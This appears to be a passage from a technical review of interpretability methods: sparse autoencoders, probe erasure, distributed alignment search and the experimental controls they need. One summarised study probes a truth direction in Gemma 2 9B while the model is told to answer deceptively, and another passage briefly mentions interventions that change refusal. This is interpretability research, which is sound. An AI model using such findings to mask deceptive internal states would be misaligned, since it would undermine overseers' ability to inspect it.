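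In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the first layers promoted a coherent group of output tokens, but many responded to a coherent group of input tokens. In the last layers, the pattern was reversed. Describing a latent by the texts that activate it is therefore likely to work better for early latents than for late ones, whose main role may be to promote a particular next token.

### The cost of a public suite

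Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders on 500 million tokens in about 12 hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU. A small research group can therefore train a single autoencoder, but covering a whole model takes many of them. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400, with over 30 million latents in total. These covered the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and of a few layers of the 27B model. They trained each one on between 4 and 16 billion tokens, and released more than 2,000 autoencoders, counting the versions with different sparsity levels.

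Gemma Scope used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind (2024) puts the compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemma Scope 2 involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters.

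Most researchers therefore use published suites, which limits them to the models, layers and sparsity levels someone else chose. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a first look that takes less compute and can show where a dictionary is worth training.

### Reconstruction compared with PCA at equal budget

If a sparse autoencoder's larger dictionary is useful, the autoencoder should reconstruct activations better than PCA when both use the same number of coefficients. Delisle and Tan compared the two methods using 64 coefficients per token. They measured error only outside the first principal component, because massive activations make that component so large that it would hide any difference between the methods.

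The comparison includes two versions of PCA. The fixed version uses the same 64 components for every token. The adaptive version picks the 64 components with the largest scores for each token, much as TopK picks latents. For each method, the table shows the unexplained share of the variance outside the first component.

| Model | Autoencoder | Adaptive PCA | Fixed PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
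| Gemma-2-2B | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.59 |

In Gemma-2-2B, choosing components separately for each token lowers PCA's error from 0.52 to 0.43, and using the learned dictionary instead lowers the error to 0.21. Part of the second gain comes from having more directions to choose from, 9,216 latents against 2,304 components. But the autoencoder has to use some of its 64 coefficients to represent the first component, whereas PCA's coefficient count excludes it. The figures come from one autoencoder per model and from activations in the training set, but overfitting is unlikely to explain them because the Gemma autoencoders' average error on new text was also 0.21.

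A sparse autoencoder's success at reconstructing activations supports the idea that each activation combines a few directions from a large set. It doesn't show that the network uses those same directions, since many other sets might reconstruct the activations equally well.

### Tests with known features

Researchers can directly check whether a sparse autoencoder has found the true features only in synthetic data, where they know what those features are. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, then looked for the latent closest to each true feature.

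When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. (A Matryoshka autoencoder contains nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own.) TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 features, while only three of them had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent.

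In a more realistic version, the most common features were active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Explained variance therefore doesn't show how many features a dictionary has recovered. It also gives more weight to common features, much as PCA does, so a dictionary can reconstruct well and still miss a rare feature.

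The synthetic task is harsh because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, which makes the interference on any one feature roughly half as large as the feature itself. The autoencoders that the same researchers trained on Gemma use 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions, or one for every 14. But TopK recovered equally common features almost perfectly, so this much interference doesn't make recovery impossible. The task is easier than reality in another respect, because its features are independent. On a separate synthetic benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions.

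### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual scores could be used to distinguish a trained autoencoder from one with random parts on real activations, where the true features are unknown. They built three baselines. The first keeps its decoder directions fixed at random values. The second trains each decoder direction but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The third keeps the encoder directions fixed at random values and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

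The table shows results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In the editing test, researchers swap latent values to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, and check whether other facts stay the same.

| Version | Explained variance | Probe, best latent | Probe, five best | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
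| Decoder random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Results were similar for automated descriptions, whose average accuracy was 0.90 for the trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the one with a nearly random decoder. The researchers conclude that high scores on these tests don't prove that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests rather than of sparse autoencoders.

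No single baseline matches the trained autoencoder on every test, so the baselines are weaker than the headline comparison suggests. The random decoder comes closest on probing and the nearly random one on editing. Across the models and layers tested, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on editing.

Training can still move a "nearly random" decoder direction a long way toward a feature. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any chosen direction at right angles to that point. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with a given feature. But a stricter limit of 0.95 lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the single-latent probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so both tests are rather insensitive to the decoder.

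Probing and automated descriptions depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The random encoder is therefore the fairest baseline for them, and the gap between it and the trained autoencoder is larger. The random encoder's best latent is 14 points above chance on the probing tasks, compared with 22 points for the trained autoencoder. Only about 30% of the random encoder's latents have descriptions that score above 0.7, while the trained autoencoder averages 0.90. Training evidently does improve how well the activity of latents matches concepts. But the random encoder's 14 points are also a reason for caution, because among 73,728 latents, some will match almost any concept by luck.

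Some editing scores barely distinguish a working autoencoder from a broken one. At layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, one baseline had an explained variance of zero and probing accuracy at chance, yet it scored 0.49 on editing, against 0.53 for the fully trained version. A score on such a test is hard to interpret without a broken autoencoder's score for comparison. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* makes such comparisons on synthetic data, using an autoencoder built from the true features as the best case and autoencoders with random weights or shuffled decoder directions as the worst.

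### Absorption, missing features and the reconstruction error

The sparsity rule can produce misleading latents. Suppose a model has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", with perpendicular directions g and s of length 1. The activation on "lion" is g + s, and two different dictionaries can reconstruct it exactly.

| Latents used for "lion" | Active latents | L1 penalty (times λ) |
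|---|---|---|
| "starts with L" and "lion" | 2 | 2 |
| one latent along g + s | 1 | 1.41 |

The second option is sparser by either measure, so training favours it. The latent for words that start with L then does not activate on "lion". This is called feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. Paulo and colleagues describe the problem with the same letter example.

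Absorption is hard to notice from the texts that activate a latent. Those texts would all contain words that start with L, so the description would fit them, even though the latent does not activate on some other L words, such as "lion". To find these exceptions, a researcher has to check labelled examples that do not activate the latent. Training a probe on the full activation does not reward it for ignoring "lion" in this way.

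Other features may have no latent. They end up in the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, which Paulo and colleagues compare to dark matter. When Delisle and Tan replaced the middle-layer activations of Pythia-6.9B with reconstructions, which leave out this error, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.97 to 3.20. The smaller Pythia-1.4B has a loss of 3.19 on the same text with no replacement. By this measure, the replacement removed the larger model's whole advantage, even though the autoencoder explained 98.7% of the total variance. In Gemma-2-2B, the loss rose only from 3.11 to 3.20.

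Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstructing the residual stream consistently harmed the model's performance more than reconstructing the output of a single attention or MLP layer. They suggest this is because each layer's output is only a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it changes the stream only slightly.

### Different latents from different seeds

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations learn partly different latents, which suggests that latents are not simply the network's features. Delisle and Tan compared runs that differed only in their random seed. They counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a latent in the other run. In nine models, between 47% and 66% of latents were shared. They cite an earlier study of Llama-3-8B that found only 30% were shared, and later work in which the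 subspaces spanned by groups of latents recurred more reliably than individual latents did.

Two latents can write the same direction but respond to different inputs, so similar directions don't guarantee similar behaviour. Li (2026) tested this on image models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li paired the latents of autoencoders trained from different seeds, removed each member of a pair in turn and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

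The share of pairs that passed ranged from 12% to 70% across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when one autoencoder had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the pairs, so the passes were not due to chance. Li needed a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and similar reading directions to predict a pass from directions alone. Counts of shared latents that use a cutoff of 0.7 may therefore overstate how many latents are interchangeable.

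### Massive activations and the most damaging latents

Researchers often select latents by how much the model's loss rises when they remove each one. In models with strong massive activations, Delisle and Tan found that the latents whose removal raised the loss most were less reproducible than the others. One would expect them to be more reproducible, since they should reflect what matters most to the model. The table gives the share of latents that recurred in another run.

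| Model | Variance in first component | All latents | 50 most damaging | 50 most damaging, first component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 47% | 5.5% | 73% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 63% | 6% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58% | 87% | 93.5% |

The cause is that TopK allows many equally good ways to write one large component. Let v be the direction of the first principal component and u any direction at right angles to it. Two latents can write

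d1 = 0.5·v + 0.87·u and d2 = 0.5·v − 0.87·u

If both are active with strength a, the parts along u cancel and the sum is a·v, as required. Since u is arbitrary, it can differ between runs.

Removing d1 alone breaks the cancellation. The reconstruction then contains −0.87a·u, a large component in a direction unrelated to the input. When there are massive activations, a is very large, and so is the damage. Delisle and Tan confirmed this in four models by removing only the part of each latent that lies outside the first component, which alone caused 88% to 100% of the damage. This is an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing, in which the replacement itself creates a harmful state.

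Here too, the result depends on the replacement value. When Delisle and Tan replaced each active latent's value with another of its own positive values instead of zero, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose to 83% in GPT-2, but only to 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

An L1 penalty adds more to the loss for the arbitrary solutions, because the pair above has a total activation of 2a, while a single latent along v has an activation of only a. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK in GPT-2 raised the recurring share of the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. Ordinary ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty had recurring shares of 95% or more in every model.

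Removing the first component before training also works, as the last column shows. For an existing autoencoder, researchers can exclude from the ranking any latent whose squared cosine with the first component is 0.01 or more. This excludes fewer than 4% of the latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recur. In Pythia-1.4B, editing five latents from the filtered list switched which of "is" and "are" was more probable to match a changed subject in 32% of sentences, while editing five from the original top 50 never did.

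Massive activations also distort explained variance. The Qwen autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. Even with that component removed, the share of all latents that recurred across seeds stayed between 44% and 68%, so most of the disagreement between seeds must have other causes.

### Better designs, replication and hypotheses

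Changing the design reduces some of these problems. Paulo and colleagues recommend transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing an activation from itself. In Gemma 2 2B, descriptions of the features in a transcoder with an added linear path scored 80% on detection, against 76% for an autoencoder of the same size. Inserting the transcoder into the model raised the loss by 0.5%, against 1.6% for the autoencoder. It showed about as much absorption, though, which makes sense because both use the sparsity rule that favors absorption. Success on synthetic data also doesn't guarantee success on a real model. TopK had by far the best recovery in the tests with known features, but on Gemma's activations its frozen versions remained competitive with the trained one.

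With any autoencoder architecture, a researcher can train several autoencoders and keep only the latents that recur. Li found a check that saves compute by comparing what two latents add to the activation at their own layer, without running the rest of the model. It predicted the result of the full ablation test incorrectly for at most 1.3% of pairs in each setting. Replication filters out latents that appear only because of the random seed, but it doesn't remove errors that the training setup favours in every run, such as absorbing "lion" if the sparsity rule favours it.

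Another reply is that a dictionary can lead to good hypotheses even if it isn't correct. Liu and Han consider sparse autoencoders well suited to detailed searches for features. Solinsky and Pakhomov used their autoencoder's latents to form hypotheses about how Pythia-70m represents grammatical number, then gathered evidence by intervening on those latents.

When latents are used this way, a wrong latent leads to a failed experiment. A missing latent is more serious, because nothing prompts the researcher to look for the feature. The synthetic tests suggest that rare features are the most likely to be missing, so a labelled probe is safer for a rare concept that the researcher can already name.

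## Testing whether the network uses a direction

A probe, PCA or a sparse autoencoder can find a candidate direction, but testing whether later layers use it requires an intervention. This works like ablating or patching a component, except that it changes only the part of the activation along that direction.

### Three edits

If v is a direction of length 1, projecting it out sets the activation's coordinate along v to zero:

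h′ = h − (h·v)v

To ablate latent i of a sparse autoencoder, a researcher subtracts what that latent adds to the reconstruction:

h′ = h − zi·di

Patching along v replaces the coordinate with its value on another input. If hA and hB are the activations on inputs A and B, the edited activation for B is

hB′ = hB + (v·hA − v·hB)v

For a subspace, the researcher swaps the coordinates along several perpendicular directions at once. Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention.

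The three-feature model shows how the edits differ when features overlap.

| Edit aimed at f1 | Active features | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project out f1 | f2 | (−1/2, 0.866) | (0, 0.866) |
| Subtract the latent for f1 | f2 | (−1/2, 0.866) | (−1/2, 0.866) |
| Subtract the latent for f1 | f1 and f2 | (1/2, 0.866) | (0, 0.866) |
| Swap in the value from an input with f1 only | f2 | (−1/2, 0.866) | (1, 0.866) |
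| Swap in the value from an input with f1 and f2 | f2 | (−1/2, 0.866) | (1/2, 0.866) |

Projecting out f1 changes the activation even when the input contains f2 but not f1, because the two directions overlap. Subtracting the latent avoids this, but removes only half of f1 when f2 is also active. The swap gives the right activation if the two inputs differ only in f1. The activations (0, 0.866) and (1, 0.866) never occur normally in this model, so edits that produce them can cause spoofing.

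Some researchers ablate a latent by setting it to zero and passing the autoencoder's reconstruction to the next layer. Sharma did this in a classifier of aircraft photographs in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The method also removes whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so Sharma also ran the classifier on the reconstruction with every latent intact to measure the effect of this reconstruction error separately.

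### Necessity and sufficiency

As with components, deleting a direction tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and writing a value into it tests whether it is sufficient to change the behaviour. Ferrando and Costa-jussà added their number direction to Spanish sentences, and the verb became plural. This showed that the direction was sufficient to change the verb, though the model might still have had other ways to represent grammatical number.

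*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) reports very different results from the two tests. Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M, a model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. The task, called parity, was to report whether the number of ones so far in a binary string is odd or even. Replacing the activation at one position just before the last layer recovered 97.5% of the difference in logits between two inputs. Deleting a probe's direction near the end of the model lowered accuracy by only 0.02%. The activation was almost sufficient to set the answer, but the direction in it that best predicted the answer seemed unnecessary.

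Even a clear result supports only a limited claim. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues discuss an intervention that changes how often a model refuses requests. The result shows that intervening at that place changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new attempts to get around refusals.

### Why deleting a probe's direction may not remove the concept

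Researchers often project a probe's direction out of the activations and treat a large drop in performance as evidence that the network needs the concept. They may also treat a small drop as evidence that it does not. Both conclusions assume that the edit removed the concept. Jiang tested this assumption by training a new probe on the edited activations.

The main experiments used small networks, with four layers and 128 dimensions, in five architectures: a transformer, two versions of Mamba and two older recurrent networks. Each network learned one of three tasks: parity, the running product of permutations of three objects, or the depth of nested brackets. There were four training runs for each combination of architecture and task, or 60 in total. In 58 of them, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. The other two were Mamba networks trained on parity, and accuracy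 fell substantially in only one of them. Deleting every direction that a multi-class probe uses didn't prevent recovery either.

Jiang explains this with an activation that stores a binary value twice:

h = (y, y)

Suppose an activation stores the value y in both of its coordinates, as (y, y), and the probe reads only the first. Projecting out that coordinate leaves (0, y), so a new probe can still read y from the second. The behaviour fails if later layers read the first coordinate, but doesn't change if they read the second. Because y is still present in both cases, neither result shows whether the behaviour depends on y.

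In the small networks, deleting the direction reduced task accuracy on bracket depth by close to a third, while the new probe recovered completely. On parity and permutations, deleting it reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%.

The example depends on the probe using only one of the two copies. A probe with equal weights would point along (1, 1), and projecting out that direction would remove y completely. More generally, projecting out a probe direction w of length 1 changes the mean difference Δ to

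Δ − (w·Δ)w

This is zero only if w and Δ lie along the same line. The most accurate probe can be almost at right angles to the mean difference (see the section on probes). Deleting the probe's direction then leaves that difference nearly intact, so a new probe can still find it.

### Erasing everything a linear probe can read

A better test of necessity removes the concept from every linear probe. Iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this by repetition:

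1. Train a probe and project out its direction.
2. Train a new probe on what remains, and project out that direction too.
3. Continue until no linear probe does better than chance.
4. Delete the whole subspace of collected directions while the network runs, and measure its behaviour.

The last step comes from amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021. They found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property does not necessarily indicate how much the network's task depends on that property.

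Erasure is also possible in a single step, with a closed-form formula. For a concept with two classes, it is

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·Δ)]·Δ

where μ is the overall mean activation and w is the Fisher discriminant. The edit measures the concept along the filter and subtracts it along the pattern. Each class mean differs from μ by a multiple of Δ, so this moves both means exactly to μ.

The edit makes the two class means identical, so no logistic probe can achieve a lower average loss on the same data than one that doesn't use the activation. This is because the logistic loss is convex, which means a probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. The edit changes activations along only one direction, so it should do less unrelated damage than deleting a large subspace. Neither method guarantees that a nonlinear probe will fail.

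Jiang used the iterative method and compared each subspace with a random one of the same dimension. The measure was the relative drop:

(normal accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (normal accuracy − chance)

Erasure lowered the small networks' performance on parity and permutations by between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of ten combinations. Erasing random subspaces lowered it by at most 0.039. Deleting one direction had therefore made representations look unnecessary when most of the performance depended on them.

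The exception was Mamba on parity, with an average drop of 0.46. In one run, after erasing 23 directions, a new probe scored 0.514, where chance is 0.5, but the network still solved the task. It may have used a nonlinear code or information stored elsewhere.

Jiang then fine-tuned two pretrained models and deleted up to 256 of their 768 dimensions.

| Task | Model | New probe after erasure | Drop, erased subspace | Drop, random subspace |
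|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
| Bracket depth | Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Bracket depth | Mamba-130M | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Chance accuracy is 0.5 for parity and 0.09 for bracket depth. The parity results are strong evidence that both models depend on what the probes read. The bracket results are weaker evidence, especially for Pythia, because removing a random third of the dimensions already lowers accuracy a lot.

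Only 4 of these 16 runs reached chance before the limit of 256 directions, so complete erasure might have harmed performance more. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity. The random subspaces had the same dimension as the erased ones but were not matched for variance. If the probes selected directions along which activations vary more, part of the gap comes from the edit removing more of the activation.

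Matching variance is easier for single directions. Jiang drew 10,000 random directions and kept the 200 whose variance was closest to the probe direction's. Deleting these directions had almost no effect, so variance can't explain the large drops that some probe directions caused.

Deleting a probe's direction can also be uninformative because the activations vary too little along it. This can happen when the researcher rescales every coordinate to the same variance before training the probe. Converting the probe's weights back to the original scale then gives larger weights to coordinates that barely change. In Mamba-130M on parity, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, which explains why deleting it reduced performance by only 0.02%.

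Choosing a layer by its probe score can also mislead. For bracket depth, Pythia-160M's probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7. In the small networks, several layers often tied for the best probe score. For Mamba, the drop was 0.12 to 0.14 when a run selected one of two tied layers and zero when it selected the other.

### Separating a probe's latents from the model's

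A sparse autoencoder can split a probe's direction into latents, which a researcher can then ablate separately. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) with a probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B Instruct. They showed the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively and recorded whether it preferred "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

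They used a Gemma Scope autoencoder with 16,384 latents at layer 20 and ranked the latents in two ways. The first ranking used the overlap between a latent's decoder direction and the probe, |w·di|. The second used the average size of the gradient of the True/False logit difference with respect to the latent. Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings, though that is more than the two or so expected by chance.

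The researchers then subtracted three groups of latents. Subtracting those near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers with 16 latents and 27% with 54. Subtracting latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and subtracting random latents flipped 1%. In every case, the model's top token was still "True" or "False".

The gap between the shared and probe-only latents shrank when the researchers chose the latents on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. The shared latents still flipped the most answers (12.2%), followed by the probe-only latents (8.5%) and the random ones (1.0%).

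The random group is a weak control because most latents are inactive on any given token. If 100 of the 16,384 were active, for example, a random set of 16 would contain an active one only about once in ten tokens. Subtracting the set would usually change nothing. The comparison with other latents that the probe uses is more informative:

| 16 latents ablated | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
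|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The latents best aligned with the probe made up 13.9% of the activation's length, against 5.7% for the shared latents, but removing them flipped half as many answers. The size of the edit therefore can't explain the difference. Projecting out the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, and the learned selection in the top row, which took account of how active each latent was as well as its alignment, flipped almost as many. A probe can evidently help to find latents that affect the answers, but a latent's alignment with the probe doesn't show how often the latent is active.

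Removing more latents can reduce the effect. The share of answers that flipped peaked at 31% when Tiwari and colleagues removed 96 shared latents, then fell to 10% when they removed all 126. The lower-ranked latents pushed the answer the other way, so removing them undid part of the change.

What the shared latents represent is less certain. Before any latents were removed, the model answered "True" to 710 of 800 test statements. Removing 16 shared latents flipped 12% of those answers but only 4% of the "False" ones. The latents might represent whether a statement is true, or they might only make the model more likely to answer "True". Repeating the test with other answer words could help distinguish these explanations.

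### Learning a direction by intervention

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction or subspace directly from interventions. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the method. For grammatical number, it would work as follows:

1. Write down a simple causal model of the task, in which one variable records whether the subject is plural.
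2. Collect pairs of sentences and work out which verb the causal model would give if that variable took its value from the other sentence.
3. Swap the activation's value along a trial direction and see which verb the network prefers.
4. Adjust the direction by gradient descent to make the expected verb more likely, and repeat.
5. Test the final direction on new pairs.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's. In the basic method, the researcher chooses the size of the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a later version that also learns the size.

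A variable can get a perfect score without being a basic unit of the computation. The original paper found perfect alignments for two variables. The researchers could not break down the first, whether two inputs were equal, into representations of those inputs. The second, whether one word entails another, turned out to consist of smaller representations of the words' identities.

### An effect through a dormant pathway

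A swap can change behaviour in the expected way even if the network normally makes no use of the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3 = x

The information travels through h3. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is called dormant.

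Now let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and swap in its value from another input x′. The hidden activation becomes

((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is 2·(x′ − x)/2 + x = x′. The swap works perfectly without touching h3. It takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit and writes it into the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on indirect-object identification. The model chooses between two names partly by tracking which came first. The researchers used DAS to find directions that carry this information and tested them on new names and sentence templates. One direction came from the neurons of an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another from the residual stream.

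The MLP's output matrix maps its 3,072 neurons to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity can't reach the rest of the model. The researchers removed the part of the MLP direction that lies in those dimensions and repeated the swap. For the residual stream, they kept only the part of the direction that the heads that copy the name can read.

| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in logit difference | Answers changed |
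|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction had a substantial effect, but removing its disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. Swapping the whole MLP activation even made the model slightly more confident in its original answer. The residual-stream direction kept its effect in both checks. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS where all the information must pass through, especially in the residual stream, and checking how the network writes to and reads from the resulting direction.

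### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations normally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so a genuine representation can also have a disconnected part. They show that even h3 in the copying network fails the test, because removing its disconnected part leaves a direction with only 20% of the original effect.

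That figure depends on the length of the remaining direction. Wu and colleagues keep its reduced length, and the same calculation gives 40% for v, the supposedly illusory direction. Rescaling both remainders to length 1, as the swapping formula assumes, gives each the full effect. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network with or without this rescaling, so the objection to it is sound.

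Wu and colleagues also criticize the MLP result. They consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find structure, and they report accuracies of around 85% in other work. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection and argue that several components usually share a task. Three components with an effect of almost 50% each could together change the answer reliably.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an explanation. The MLP could contain two subspaces that carry the information and normally cancel out, in which case a swap along one of them would reveal real structure in the network. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. That result is hard to reconcile with training having created the pathway.

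Both sides agree that fitting a direction to too little data is risky. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that training on a single pair can produce a direction that just returns the other fact's answer. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

### Comparing a learned direction with the whole activation

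*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares every learned direction with a swap of the whole activation at the same place. This swap involves no training, so it measures what the network itself passes on from there.

Let δ be the difference between the two activations and g the gradient of the metric. For small changes, swapping along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

(g·d)(d·δ)

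These effects add up to g·δ, the effect of swapping the whole activation, when summed over a complete set of perpendicular directions. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole activation only if the combined effect of the other directions has the opposite sign.

Suppose δ = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1). The whole swap has an effect of 1. Swapping only the component along the direction halfway between δ and g has an effect of 1.207, and swapping only the perpendicular component has an effect of −0.207. If g is (0, 1) instead, the whole swap has no effect, but swapping along the halfway direction still has an effect of 1/2, which is another example of the dormant pathway.

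DAS usually trains with a loss that rewards ever larger effects, so it tends to select such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small models. The learned direction had a significantly larger effect than the whole activation at 16,489 (90%) of them. At 4,300 combinations, the learned direction had an effect although swapping the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire input.

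Changing only the loss removed most of the excess effect. Just before the output, directions trained with the standard loss had median effects 1.64 to 3.00 times as large as the effect of changing the input, depending on the model. When the loss instead targeted the actual effect of changing the input, the result differed from that target by a median of 3%. Inside the network, a loss that targeted the whole activation's effect also gave results close to its target. The mean difference, which needs no training by intervention, came close too, although this comparison left out indirect-object identification.

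Much of the excess inside the models depended on attention. When the researchers held all later attention patterns fixed, 58% of the excess disappeared, while swaps of whole activations kept 90% of their effect. A learned direction can evidently make later tokens attend to a position they would otherwise largely ignore. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such cases pernicious and distinguishes them from unnatural activations that don't affect behaviour.

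Testing on new examples doesn't remove an excess that all examples share, and comparing a direction with the whole activation doesn't prove that the direction is the right one. In the copying network, v has exactly the same effect as the whole activation. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accept as genuine has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%). The comparison shows how much of an effect the network produces by itself, but a researcher still has to find out which parts of the network write to the direction and which read from it.

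### A checklist of controls

Each control rules out a different error, so an experiment that passes one still needs the others. Tiwari and colleagues, for example, confirmed that the model still answered "True" or "False", but an edit could pass that check and still damage the model on other text. Sadeghi and Becker's measure of side effects on neutral Wikipedia sentences would detect this damage.

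| Control | What to do | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Same activation | Read and edit the activation at exactly the same point in the network | The probe and the edit concern different vectors |
| New probe | Train a probe on the edited activations and report its accuracy | The concept is still readable |
| Random subspaces | Match the number of dimensions and the variance | Any deletion of that size would do similar damage |
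| Random latents | Match how often and how strongly the latents fire on the test inputs | The control removes nothing because its latents are inactive |
| Plain reconstruction | If the edit uses the autoencoder's output, run the network on that output with all latents intact | Reconstruction error causes the damage |
| Whole activation | Swap all of it at the same place | A learned direction has an effect that the network doesn't normally produce |
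| Neutral text | Apply the same edit to unrelated text and measure the change in predictions | The edit damages the network in general |
| Held-out data | Choose the layer, direction or latents on some examples and test on others, with new words and templates | The result fits only the examples used to find it |

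## The tools compared on the same tasks

The controls in the previous section can show that a direction matters, but not which tool is most likely to find it. To learn that, researchers run several tools on the same task and score them the same way. The choice of task affects the ranking. If the score measures how well a tool predicts labels, tools trained on those labels have an advantage, and if there are no labels, a probe can't be trained.

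### Detecting a labelled concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared ordinary probes with sparse autoencoders on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some tasks were simple, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, and others were hard, such as whether one sentence logically follows from another. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and saved the last token's activation at layer 20.

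The study trained five kinds of classifier on the activations: logistic regression, regression on the leading principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. It compared these with k-sparse probes, with k set to 16 or 128, trained on latents from Gemma Scope autoencoders.

With this many candidates, some autoencoder probe will get a high test score by luck. To prevent this, the researchers used a test they call the "quiver of arrows":

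1. Train the five ordinary classifiers and choose the one with the best AUROC on validation data.
2. Record its AUROC on separate test data.
3. Add the autoencoder probes to the candidates, choose again by validation score and record the test score of the new choice.
4. Subtract the first test score from the second to get the benefit of having the autoencoder.

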